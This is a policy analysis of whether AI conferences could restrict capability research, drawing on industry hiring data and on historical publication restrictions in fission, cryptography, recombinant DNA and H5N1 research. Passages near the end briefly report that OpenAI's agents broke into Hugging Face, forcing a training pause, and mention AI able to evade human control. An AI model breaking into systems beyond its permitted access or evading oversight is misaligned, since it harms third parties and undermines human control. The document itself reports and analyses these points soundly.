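People who join a top firm publish much less afterwards. Miserocchi and colleagues compared them with people who took tenure-track jobs, over the five years before and after the move. By the fifth year after the move, those at top firms were publishing an estimated 57% fewer papers than they otherwise would have. The fall was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers.

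This adds up to about 1,050 missing AI papers a year, a fifth as many as NeurIPS accepted for its main track in 2025. The estimate depends on how much these researchers would have published had they stayed at a university. They were publishing unusually fast before they moved, perhaps to get hired, and might have slowed down anyway. If they would have kept speeding up, the real loss is larger.

The American data show a similar pattern. Researchers who left academia permanently wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents, according to Akcigit and colleagues. A patent's owner has to describe the invention publicly but gains a legal right, at least in principle, to stop others from using it. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, said in the Chinese news report on AI start-ups that Google had patented parts of the Transformer and nobody paid it for them.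 A company that concludes from this that patents offer little protection has a reason to keep its inventions secret instead.

The papers companies still publish are often influential. People who moved to top firms became more likely, relative to those who stayed in academia, to write an AI paper among the most-cited 10%. This can be consistent with the drop in industry papers among the 100 most cited, because the hiring data end earlier and use a much lower bar. Companies may have kept publishing good work while withholding more of their best after competition increased. The available counts can't confirm this, since nobody outside the companies knows what the unpublished papers would have contained.

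Research on security, robotics and software testing tools also fell sharply among people who moved to industry. Experts in these fields could help a venue decide which papers are dangerous, but a conference that wanted to set up a safety panel would find fewer of them publishing independently.

### Company influence inside the venues

Companies pay conferences mainly to meet people they might hire. ICLR sponsors paid between $5,000 and $100,000, depending on the level of exposure, and usually got a booth and a chance to hold recruiting events. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta sponsored every meeting from 2017 to 2025. Students and postdocs with an accepted paper became about 10 percentage points more likely to work for one of that year's sponsors within three years, according to Miserocchi and colleagues.

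Most of that increase came from the six large firms, which sponsored nearly every year and would have hired many of these people anyway. Sponsorship itself had a smaller effect. Accepted students were about 1 percentage point more likely to join one of the other sponsors within a year, but no more likely to join companies that had sponsored only the year before or after. Meeting recruiters at the conference therefore seems to help a little.

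None of this shows that sponsors influence which papers conferences accept. The NeurIPS sanctions dispute is some evidence against it, since the original rule barred Huawei, a past sponsor. But the organisers hadn't meant the rule to be so broad, so they never had to choose between the rule and the sponsor's money.

Companies probably influence conferences more through their employees than through sponsorship. Conferences recruit reviewers from their authors, and many authors work for companies. Company employees also serve in senior roles, though two Tencent researchers turned such roles down this spring. NeurIPS could use the affiliations it already collects to publish how many of its reviewers, area chairs and program chairs have ties to a frontier lab.

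The effect would depend on how the venue counted votes. Suppose 30% of reviewers work for companies and each paper gets three reviewers at random. If restricting a paper required all three reviewers to agree, company employees could block a restriction on about 66% of papers, the share with at least one company reviewer. Under majority voting, they could block one by themselves on only about 22%, the share with two or more. The 30% is invented, and many company researchers would vote for a restriction they thought was justified. Some would have a reason to restrict a competitor's paper.

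University researchers may have company ties as well. A growing share of AI academics' income comes from second jobs, and Akcigit and colleagues think their data understate this because tax records for consulting are missing. Before ChatGPT, labs such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta's research group often let professors keep a part-time university post. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) found professors divided on whether these arrangements had become rarer. If they have become rarer, conflicts of interest will be easier to spot, but fewer people will have both inside knowledge and a university's freedom to speak.

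Companies are also hiring people who study AI's effects on society. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim lists three economists and two philosophers who recently left universities for the Anthropic Institute or Google DeepMind, and compares the trend to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they regulate. The comparison is reasonable, though five examples are weak evidence of a trend. The plan for a NeurIPS disclosure panel called for five to seven experts without close ties to the labs, and each hire like these leaves one fewer person who might have served on it.

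### Why secrecy need not slow research

A company can keep a method secret and still use it. With the hypothetical half-cost method, for instance, it could train a larger model on the same budget, and only people outside the company would go without it.

Secrecy slows progress under some conditions. Suppose five labs each discover one method a year that cuts training costs by 20%, and the methods can be combined.

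| Who publishes | Training cost at a lab that withholds | Training cost at a lab that publishes |
|---|---|---|
| All five labs | | 33% of the original |
| Four labs | 33% | 41% |
| None | 80% | |

If one of five labs keeps its method secret, it can still read the other four papers, so its own progress is unaffected and the others fall slightly behind. If all five keep their methods secret, each has only its own, and all advance much more slowly. General secrecy could therefore slow the field, but a venue rule that stops university papers while companies continue in private would mostly widen the gap between universities and companies.

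The last row of the table understates how quickly labs would progress, because secrets leak and different labs find the same things. Secrets can leak when staff move. In data from Miserocchi and colleagues, about 6% of the researchers at the six large firms left the group in an average year, with about 5% going to other companies and only 0.6% to academia. Their knowledge would have reached competitors far more often than universities, which undermines the hope that secrecy will restrain the leading companies.

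Some companies may soon keep whole models to themselves. Mills (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees at both companies fear some of their unreleased models are too unsafe to release. According to Parekh (2026), in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, people inside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

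Not training a model would slow the company down, but if it trained one and kept it for internal use, its researchers could still use the model to write code, run experiments and design the next one. Keeping the model internal would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but rivals and safety researchers would know less about what it could do. Commenting on the start-up study, Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly said that AI research could speed up the development of harmful models whether companies published it or kept it secret.

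Secrecy does have drawbacks for the company. It loses the chance for outsiders to find mistakes in its methods or improve them, as they did with the Transformer. Its researchers may also leave for an employer that lets them publish. A company that is well ahead needs less outside help, so these drawbacks are probably smallest for the labs that a capability rule is most meant to slow.

### Who is still within reach

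Companies still need venues to help them recruit. The hiring study suggests that they use conference papers to find good researchers, and top firms list publications among their preferred qualifications. Some of the researchers they want to hire care about scientific credit and would be less attracted to a lab that never let anyone publish. DeepMind publishes hundreds of papers a year, so it probably benefits from doing so.

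But a company can still recruit by reading the list of accepted papers and contacting their authors, even if the conference has barred its employees from submitting. The conference could also ban the company from sponsoring and recruiting at the meeting, but it would lose the sponsorship money. The 1-point effect for smaller sponsors suggests that such a ban would only inconvenience them, and it would matter even less to a famous lab that students already want to join.

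Credit gives venues more leverage over individual researchers than over their employers. Researchers who want to return to a university, or to be known outside their company, need a public record. Among employees of the six firms, publishing an AI paper was associated with an increase of about a third of a percentage point in the chance of moving to academia the next year. That is a large increase relative to the usual rate of 0.6%, but very few people make the move.

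Universities are much more exposed to a venue's penalties. They produced 68% of AI papers in 2024 and remain the main source of the most-cited ones. Some groups outside the large companies also make strong models. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI built OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several tests, according to Stanford HAI. The gains came largely from careful selection and cleaning of data, and others can learn such methods from a conference paper. A rule against such papers could slow the spread of cheap, capable models even if it didn't affect the largest labs.

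Conference and journal restrictions would have less effect on groups that release the models themselves. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, one of the largest producers of notable models, have their own reasons to make weights public. They can upload them to Hugging Face without a conference's approval, and the number of uploads there has tripled since 2023. If a venue refused the accompanying paper, anybody could still download the model.

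The best argument for a venue rule may be that it could change what students study, because companies recruit people whose papers have been accepted. If students moved from making training cheaper to, for example, testing models for dangerous behaviour, new lab employees would have different skills and perhaps different interests. This would take years, and companies could retrain the people they hired or select them by other means, such as published code or programming contest results. A student determined to work on making training cheaper could also leave university early and do it inside a company, where no conference would review the results.

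## What happened when other sciences tried to restrict publication?

In 1939, physicists tried to restrict publication of research on nuclear fission. Only a few laboratories could do the important experiments, and companies were not an obstacle, but the attempt failed because one group refused. A second attempt in 1940 succeeded. Cryptographers, molecular biologists and flu researchers later faced similar problems. Their experience helps test the claim that scientists follow such norms only when a government or funder backs them.

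### Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to Britain, worried about nuclear weapons before anybody had discovered fission. He saw that if a particle striking an atom released two more, the reaction could spread from atom to atom and end in an explosion. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction was unworkable, correctly for the versions he was then considering, and they found scientific secrecy alien.

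News of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. The danger now depended on how many neutrons, if any, each splitting atom released. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris. In reminiscences published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled suggesting that physicists in England, France and America discuss the question privately and publish nothing if neutrons did appear. The letter said that a cable might follow, but none came, and the French did not reply. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard without mentioning secrecy. In March the French reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

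Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard then pressed for secrecy. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to delay publishing the papers.

Szilard's friends cabled a fuller plan to Paris at the end of March. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. The organisers also brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

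Joliot's final answer was "MY OPINION IS TO PUBLISH NOW". According to Weart, he gave this answer partly because he disliked secrecy on principle and his team needed to be first with their discoveries to get money for work on nuclear power. The team also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented agreement that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found the agreement more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

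The French also believed the Americans had already broken the silence, because a news release had described work by the Washington group. Smyth's official US government account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, similarly blames a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Szilard replied that the Washington result was harmless, but the French did not change their minds. Researchers who expect others to publish can easily mistake a harmless paper for a breach.

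Nobody could punish Joliot, but Szilard thought the Americans should still keep their results private, because they could then read the French papers while the French could not read theirs. This would have been a small penalty that a group of researchers could impose without a journal's help. The Columbia group asked George Pegram, a senior physicist, to decide. He concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the group published.

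On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist decided to warn his government, and German scientists wrote to two ministries in Berlin. According to Weart, the paper prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

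### The American fission committee of 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but American physicists kept publishing. Szilard hoped that a new government committee on uranium would impose secrecy, but at a meeting in April 1940 the only suggestion he got was that physicists might censor themselves.

He had already started with his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how a nuclear reactor might work and asked the journal to delay printing it. In his covering letter, Szilard (1940) told Tate that the government had shown some interest in the subject and suggested inquiries in Washington. He also proposed paying young physicists extra if they held back papers, because they had not yet made their names. A venue that asked doctoral students to withhold capability research would face the same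 problem.

Withholding one measurement may have hindered German reactor research. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon would do. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but complied when Pegram asked. German scientists later wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

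Other authors did not recognise the danger in their own papers. Louis Turner at Princeton did not realise that he had found the easiest route to a bomb when he described how a reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper. But in June the *Physical Review* published Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's report of the first step of the same process. They had not connected their work with fission. A rule that relies on authors to declare risks would have missed both papers.

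Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then set up a system that worked. He got his division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to appoint a committee on publications. Smyth dates his proposal to April 1940, and Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. Breit asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by mail for comment, released the harmless ones and withheld the rest, which only a limited number of researchers could see. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

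Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The restrictions spread beyond fission. TIME reported that the Academy and the Research Council had announced voluntary censorship of all American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little new work to print that it appeared monthly instead of twice a month.

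By the end of the war the army was deciding what to keep secret. According to APS News (2024), Tate received a statement in 1946 that the army wanted to make scientific information generally available unless this would endanger national security.

### Voluntary review in cryptography

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had long dominated cryptography when university researchers began publishing important methods in the 1970s. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the engineering society IEEE in a letter that an upcoming conference might violate arms export law. He gave only his home address, and the agency's director said Meyer had acted on his own.

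The letter frightened people even though the government took no action. Stanford's lawyer advised Martin Hellman, a professor there, to present his students' papers for them, because the university could more easily justify defending an employee and a long court case would be harder on a doctoral student (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). The conference went ahead, and the students stood beside Hellman while he spoke.

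The agency's new director, Bobby Inman, first sought a law. A draft would have created a board that could restrict sensitive material for up to five years, with prison for people who disobeyed. NSA's declassified history calls the draft "basically dead on arrival". Inman then turned to persuasion, and at his request the American Council on Education brought together researchers, university administrators and an NSA lawyer to look for a compromise.

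The group recommended a voluntary system, which *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes in detail. Authors would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency could ask for changes or a delay and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the result.

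George Davida, a computer scientist, was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He thought it was too hard to separate basic research from knowledge that people could use directly, and feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. The government had briefly put one of his own inventions under a secrecy order.

By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and judged two of them sensitive. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. But Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, says the system had failed, and quotes a 1982 book's judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Both could be partly right, because 46 was a substantial number in a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year, but many authors may have sent nothing. The Massachusetts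 Institute of Technology, for instance, routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA, but sent them to other researchers for comment at the same time. This kind of review could give the agency early notice of a result without keeping it secret.

The agency could also put pressure on researchers through funding, since it reviewed cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation, a major government funder, and started its own grant programme. Pierce reports that it threatened to use restrictive laws when researchers did not cooperate. The government did use the export rules in August 1982 to get more than 100 unclassified papers removed from an optical engineering conference in San Diego. The NSA had questioned only two papers under the voluntary system, which shows how much broader a restriction can become when officials don't need authors to agree.

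Even experts with early access missed the result they would most have wanted to stop. The agency reviewed the grant application behind RSA, an encryption method that later protected much of the internet's traffic, and returned it without comment. According to the agency's own history, the wording was too general for reviewers to spot the threat. A magazine described the method in 1977, and 7,000 people then wrote to the inventors for a copy of the report.

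Voluntary review lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. By 1994, according to the NSA's history, a study counted 1,952 encryption products distributed in 33 countries. Inman also came to think he had misjudged the danger, because foreign governments had adopted the new methods more slowly than he expected. He told Corrigan-Gibbs he would now worry more about how quickly companies could get encryption to protect their own secrets.

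### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists restricted experiments but left researchers free to publish what they already knew. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group was particularly concerned about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and about inserting genes from animal viruses.

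The request had no legal force, but researchers generally seem to have followed it until they met at Asilomar in California the following February. Some prominent scientists there opposed new rules. Most participants agreed to resume work with safety precautions that depended on the danger, but to keep avoiding the riskiest experiments.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules in 1976. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* treats that year as the end of biologists' freedom from government control. Researchers with NIH grants could now lose their funding for breaking the rules, but the rules did not bind companies that took no NIH money. The earlier voluntary pause had lasted about seven months and seems to have held without a penalty. Biologists knew it was temporary and that a meeting would reconsider it, which made it much easier to accept than a permanent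 ban.

### The H5N1 papers

In October 2011 two groups submitted papers describing how they had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, for advice.

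In December the board recommended removing key details from both papers. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains that only selected scientists would get the full versions. The journals were free to ignore the board's advice. But the NIH had funded the research, as Collins (2012) noted in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, so the authors had reason to care what American officials thought. Flu researchers also agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of experiment.

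The board met again in late March to consider revised versions and changed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. According to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012), the members had seen new information from the authors, unpublished data on the spread of disease, and security information. Kawaoka told Scientific American that he thought a better understanding of the benefits to public health had influenced the members. His team had been able to explain how few mutations in one viral protein separated existing viruses from one that could spread this way.

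The board had learned more before it changed its decision, so the change was not simply the kind of inconsistency that NeurIPS found when two committees judged the same papers. But a third of the members still voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, though they had seen the same evidence as the rest. CTV News reported that one member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the decision only "kicked the can down the road". Fouchier had told the board about another mutation that made it easier to produce a virus that spreads between mammals, and Osterholm expected a new dispute over it.

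The day before the board announced its decision, the United States introduced a policy requiring federal agencies to review the risks of research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, which he did under protest. Both papers appeared by the end of June, and the researchers ended their pause in January 2013.

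### How the fields differ

The table compares the four cases with AI on the features that seem to have mattered most. The entries are judgements based on the histories above.

| Case | Capable groups | Recognising dangerous work | Control over funding or materials | Commercial research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–1940 | A handful; only two first looked for neutrons from fission | Fairly easy by topic, though some authors missed the danger | Weak; government money was only beginning | Very little |
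| Cryptography, around 1980 | A few dozen researchers | Hard, even for the NSA | Strong over grants, almost none over materials | Growing fast |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976 | More laboratories every year | Fairly easy by type of experiment | Strong in the US through NIH grants | Little at first |
| H5N1, 2011–2012 | Few, because the work needs secure laboratories | Easy by virus and experiment; hard to weigh against benefits | Strong through grants and laboratory rules | Very little |
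| AI | Many for new methods, few for the largest models | Hard for general methods | Weak over companies | Most of the leading models |

Having few capable groups made an agreement to withhold results possible but did not guarantee it. In early 1939 only the French and Columbia groups were looking for neutrons from fission, though each thought it had many competitors. With so few groups, one refusal was enough to make everyone else's silence seem pointless. In a larger field, a single defector may matter less on any one paper because other researchers will have the same important ideas, but more people might defect.

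Restrictions also worked better when people could identify the covered work by its subject. Breit could ask editors for every paper on fission, and the 2012 American policy listed 15 agents. Pierce gives the example of American press censorship, which was largely ineffective in the First World War because information that some publications withheld appeared in others that were not taking part. In the Second World War, the government issued a narrow code listing types of military information that might help an enemy, and voluntary compliance was generally good. A short list is easier to follow than a general duty to avoid harm, though the two wars also differed in other ways.

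Officials could use funding to influence researchers who disagreed with a restriction, and Inman's staff did so when they could not get a law. Funding gave them much less influence once companies had their own reasons to pay for the work. IBM was developing encryption for banks before the voluntary review existed, and commercial demand eventually made the review irrelevant.

### Do norms need a government behind them?

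The claim that scientists restrain themselves only under official pressure fits cryptography fairly well. Researchers who joined the voluntary review knew that the agency had sought a law and might still use the export rules. The claim also partly fits the H5N1 case, where the researchers depended on public money and the journals were waiting for a government decision. The 1939 attempt had no official support and failed.

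Breit's committee is the best counterexample. Weart writes that physicists ran it "with no government participation", and it controlled publication long before the United States entered the war. Editors could refuse to print a paper, and they cooperated without a court or funding agency forcing them to. The recombinant DNA pause is a weaker counterexample, because Berg's group worked under the National Academy of Sciences and its letter asked the NIH to prepare guidelines.

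Some authors may have complied because they thought the government was more involved than it was. The National Research Council was a prestigious national body, and when Szilard asked Turner to hold back his paper, he implied that an official effort to withhold papers was already under way. More importantly, Germany was defeating France as Breit wrote his letters. American physicists knew which enemy would use their results, and several of them had fled Germany or its allies.

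The claim is therefore too strong. Scientists can enforce a norm themselves for a limited time if they are few, agree on the threat and publish through a small number of editors. Breit also protected scientists' claims to priority, but Szilard's plan had promised the same. Between 1939 and 1940, however, people came to believe in the danger, and a respected scientist with an institutional position took over the request.

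### Where AI resembles these cases

AI researchers share several of Joliot's reasons for refusing. They compete to publish first, need results to attract money, and doubt that every rival would keep a promise not to publish. They also disagree about how serious the danger is, as Fermi and Szilard did. But AI has no equivalent of Tate, whose journal handled nearly all the important papers in one country, and its researchers have no common wartime enemy. Chinese and American researchers publish at the same conferences, so a rule meant to keep results from either country would divide the people who had to enforce it.

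The carbon measurement is the closest parallel to AI in the fission story. Knowing which approach works can save a competitor years, even if it already understands the theory. The work that frontier labs already keep private probably includes many results like this.

Cryptography is the most similar case overall. Both fields produce general methods that have large commercial uses and can be used to protect people or to harm them. A new idea in either field can spread as text, though training the largest AI models takes far more equipment than writing an encryption program. The main difference is that AI research is a much larger field. NeurIPS alone now receives more than 200 times as many papers a year as cryptographers published around 1980. Wallerstein warned then that the arrangement might not suit other fields, because few had such a small community or an agency with so much relevant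 expertise.

Researchers working on recombinant DNA raised the alarm about their own work, as some AI researchers have. But Berg and his colleagues mainly feared that an experiment might release something harmful, and a laboratory could reduce that risk with better containment. AI developers face a similar risk when they test powerful agents, as the incident at Hugging Face showed. Containment would not help with a paper on cheaper training, because the work is harmless in the laboratory and matters because of what other people build with it. The biologists also relied heavily on public grants, whereas the largest AI companies pay for their own research.

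The H5N1 dispute is the most useful model for a narrow rule against misuse. The papers had an identifiable danger, experts could discuss which details to remove, and the journals could wait a few months. Some AI papers, such as one describing a system for designing pathogens, are like this. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that biology also has specialist organisations that classify microorganisms by risk, which gives reviewers a starting point. A board asked to judge the half-cost paper would have no comparable classification of training methods to consult, because nobody maintains one.

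## What could enforce a restriction that venues cannot?

A conference cannot penalise a company for using a method that the company never submits. Employers, funders and governments control things that matter more to such a company or its staff, including salaries, grants and legal penalties. The table compares five possible supports for a venue's rule, with entries inferred from what each body controls.

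| Support | Whom it reaches | What it can penalise | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule across venues | Authors who want a paper at any major conference | Taking a refused paper to another member conference | Preprints, company websites and unpublished work |
| Funders and universities | Researchers who need grants or academic jobs | Skipping a review, or breaking promises made in it | Companies that pay for their own research |
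| Company review | The company's own staff | Publishing, or continuing a project, without approval | Competitors, and projects that managers want |
| Employee pressure | Companies that depend on scarce researchers | Unpopular decisions, through protest or resignation | Decisions that staff support or never hear about |
| Law | People and companies within one country's reach | Failing to report or disclose, and in rare cases publishing | Other countries, and most publication in the US |

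### A common rule across venues

If NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR adopted the same rule, authors could not resubmit a paper rejected by one of them to the other two. But venues don't adopt common rules by default, even on simpler questions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) surveys 63 AI and language conferences and 48 medical journals on whether reviewers may use AI, and describes policies that vary between research communities.

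The ban on submitting one paper to two conferences at once is a more encouraging precedent, because a conference can enforce it fully only if it knows what other conferences are reviewing. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026), about the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reports that several authors were confused or surprised to learn that they had broken this rule. AAAI's 2027 policy explicitly forbids disguised duplicates, and NeurIPS and ICML have updated their policies. The paper recommends that authors confirm compliance when they submit and that organisers have checking software ready before the deadline.

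Conferences could adapt both measures to a capability rule. Authors would declare any earlier refusal, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggested, and software would check for refused papers under new titles. These measures would probably catch the half-cost paper if it were sent to ICML after NeurIPS refused it, but they would do nothing if it were posted online.

A shared penalty could also be small, which would make venues more willing to use it. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) proposes "OpenReview Points", which researchers would earn by reviewing and spend at any major conference. The points are meant to improve reviewing, but conferences could also deduct them from authors who posted a paper during a safety hold. Like a ban, this would deter a student more than a company team.

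The venues would still have to agree on which work is dangerous. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, suggests that the conference learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments and organisations nominate the panel's experts, who seek agreement through discussion instead of voting and can record their dissent. Bommasani proposes seeking consensus on public policy, but a similar process could produce a list of restricted topics. The climate panel has taken 37 years to produce six main reports, so AI researchers would need a much faster process. Bommasani also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, which would make it an awkward judge of what companies may publish.

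### Conditions set by funders and universities

A funder can ask about danger before researchers have a result to publish. US boards that approve studies on human subjects seldom ask about the dangers of AI research, because federal rules bar them from considering the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. In 2020, Stanford University set up a separate Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to consider such effects. The paper *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's design and first year.

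Researchers who apply for a grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) attach a short statement of their project's risks to society and how they will reduce those risks. HAI first selects proposals on merit. A panel of faculty from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and political science then reviews the selected proposals, raises risks that the researchers missed and asks for changes. HAI releases the money only after the researchers complete this process. The panel can recommend against funding a project, but HAI makes the final decision.

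In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 35 of them for small seed grants. It went back to the researchers at least once on all six large proposals and 29% of the seed proposals, about 16 in total. In surveys, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. People from outside the ESR and the funding programme conducted the follow-up interviews, which makes candid answers more likely, but researchers who hope for more money from a programme still have some reason to speak well of its rules. The survey also can't show whether the changes prevented any harm.

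The ESR has since become a routine part of HAI's grants. In a submission to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) counted more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth $67 million. Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of HAI projects, second only to bias at 80%.

One team planned to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel encouraged them to go further. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, they found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the ESR, which began work on a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine. A conference reviewing the finished paper could have asked for a warning, but only after the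 team had built the tool.

The ESR is much less suited to slowing AI progress. General progress in AI is not among the seven most common risks that Stanford HAI lists, and the panel prefers to judge a technology in the setting where people will use it, but a more efficient training method has no particular setting. A funder would also have to judge the method before anyone knew how well it worked. The team behind the half-cost paper would have proposed to study efficient training without knowing whether they would save 2% or 50%. Similarly, the NSA's reviewers read the grant application behind RSA and did not foresee what it would lead to.

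Large funders can run this kind of review too. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* describes how the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme applied an ethics procedure to every proposal it considered funding. Applicants completed a checklist, at least two outside experts screened the proposals that needed it, and complex cases received a fuller assessment. Stanford HAI suggests that the National Science Foundation add one or two reviewers to its existing panels, which would be cheaper than a separate process.

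Universities could go further and refuse to count restricted papers towards a doctorate or promotion. That would affect a student and her supervisor but not their co-author at a frontier lab, and it would give the student another reason to join the lab.

### Review inside companies

Managers can impose stronger penalties than any conference, because they set salaries, allocate computing time and can dismiss people. The Partnership on AI's white paper recommended that research leaders review a project's possible consequences before publication and commend researchers who identify harmful ones. Such praise would help because people rarely volunteer information that could delay their own work.

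Since 2013, Microsoft Research has had an ethics review programme that considers effects on communities and societies. Bernstein and colleagues, who took inspiration from it, suggest that companies could make review a condition of hiring interns or permanent staff, as Stanford makes it a condition of grants. At a frontier lab, making review a condition of computing time would probably give reviewers more leverage, since researchers need that time to run large experiments.

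Such a board could stop the company from using the half-cost method, which no conference could do. But the company would give up a large saving, and its competitors might find the method anyway. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats safety among the labs as a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each believes it gains by defecting. OpenAI's charter makes one exception to competition, promising that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does, and will help that project instead. This promise applies to the end of a race and doesn't affect which training methods OpenAI uses or publishes now.

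Companies sometimes stop work without an agreement. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had caused the incident itself, so it had reasons to act that it would not have for a paper on cheaper training.

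A venue can't rely on company review to apply its rule, because the company's goals may conflict with the venue's. DeepMind's managers reportedly held back papers to protect the company's lead. Managers with that goal could approve a dangerous paper that wouldn't help competitors and block a harmless one that would.

### Reporting dangerous capabilities in confidence

Some policy researchers want developers to report dangerous capabilities to the government before the public learns the details. They borrow the idea from how researchers report software flaws. A developer or outside researcher would send evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to the agencies and companies best able to respond, which would prepare defences while the details stayed private.

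The proposal covers AI that could help non-experts make biological weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. A 2023 executive order required certain reports from developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Suppose someone improves a public tool for biological design so that it becomes much better at designing pathogens. The coordinator could alert health agencies, which would track the technology and start on countermeasures. A conference could support the system by asking researchers to report such work to the coordinator first, then holding the paper for a fixed period while the agencies work on a defence. The conference would not have to find its own experts on biological weapons.

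The system would depend heavily on its definition of a dangerous capability. If the definition were vague, companies that feared punishment for staying silent might report more than the coordinator could handle. Others might report nothing if they were unsure the law protected them. A developer could also report a capability honestly and keep using it.

The half-cost method would not belong in this system at all, because it gives a model no new dangerous ability.

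### Employee pressure and "Pacing the Frontier"

Frontier labs compete hard for a small number of researchers, so their employees can sometimes influence them when outsiders cannot. Google published AI principles in 2018 after its staff protested against a Pentagon contract. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the company then promised not to develop technologies designed to cause harm, or surveillance that violated international norms. Employees had won this promise, but they had no way to stop managers from dropping it in February 2025. In the 2026 letter, employees again asked for limits on military AI, and TechRadar was unsure whether the letter would change anything.

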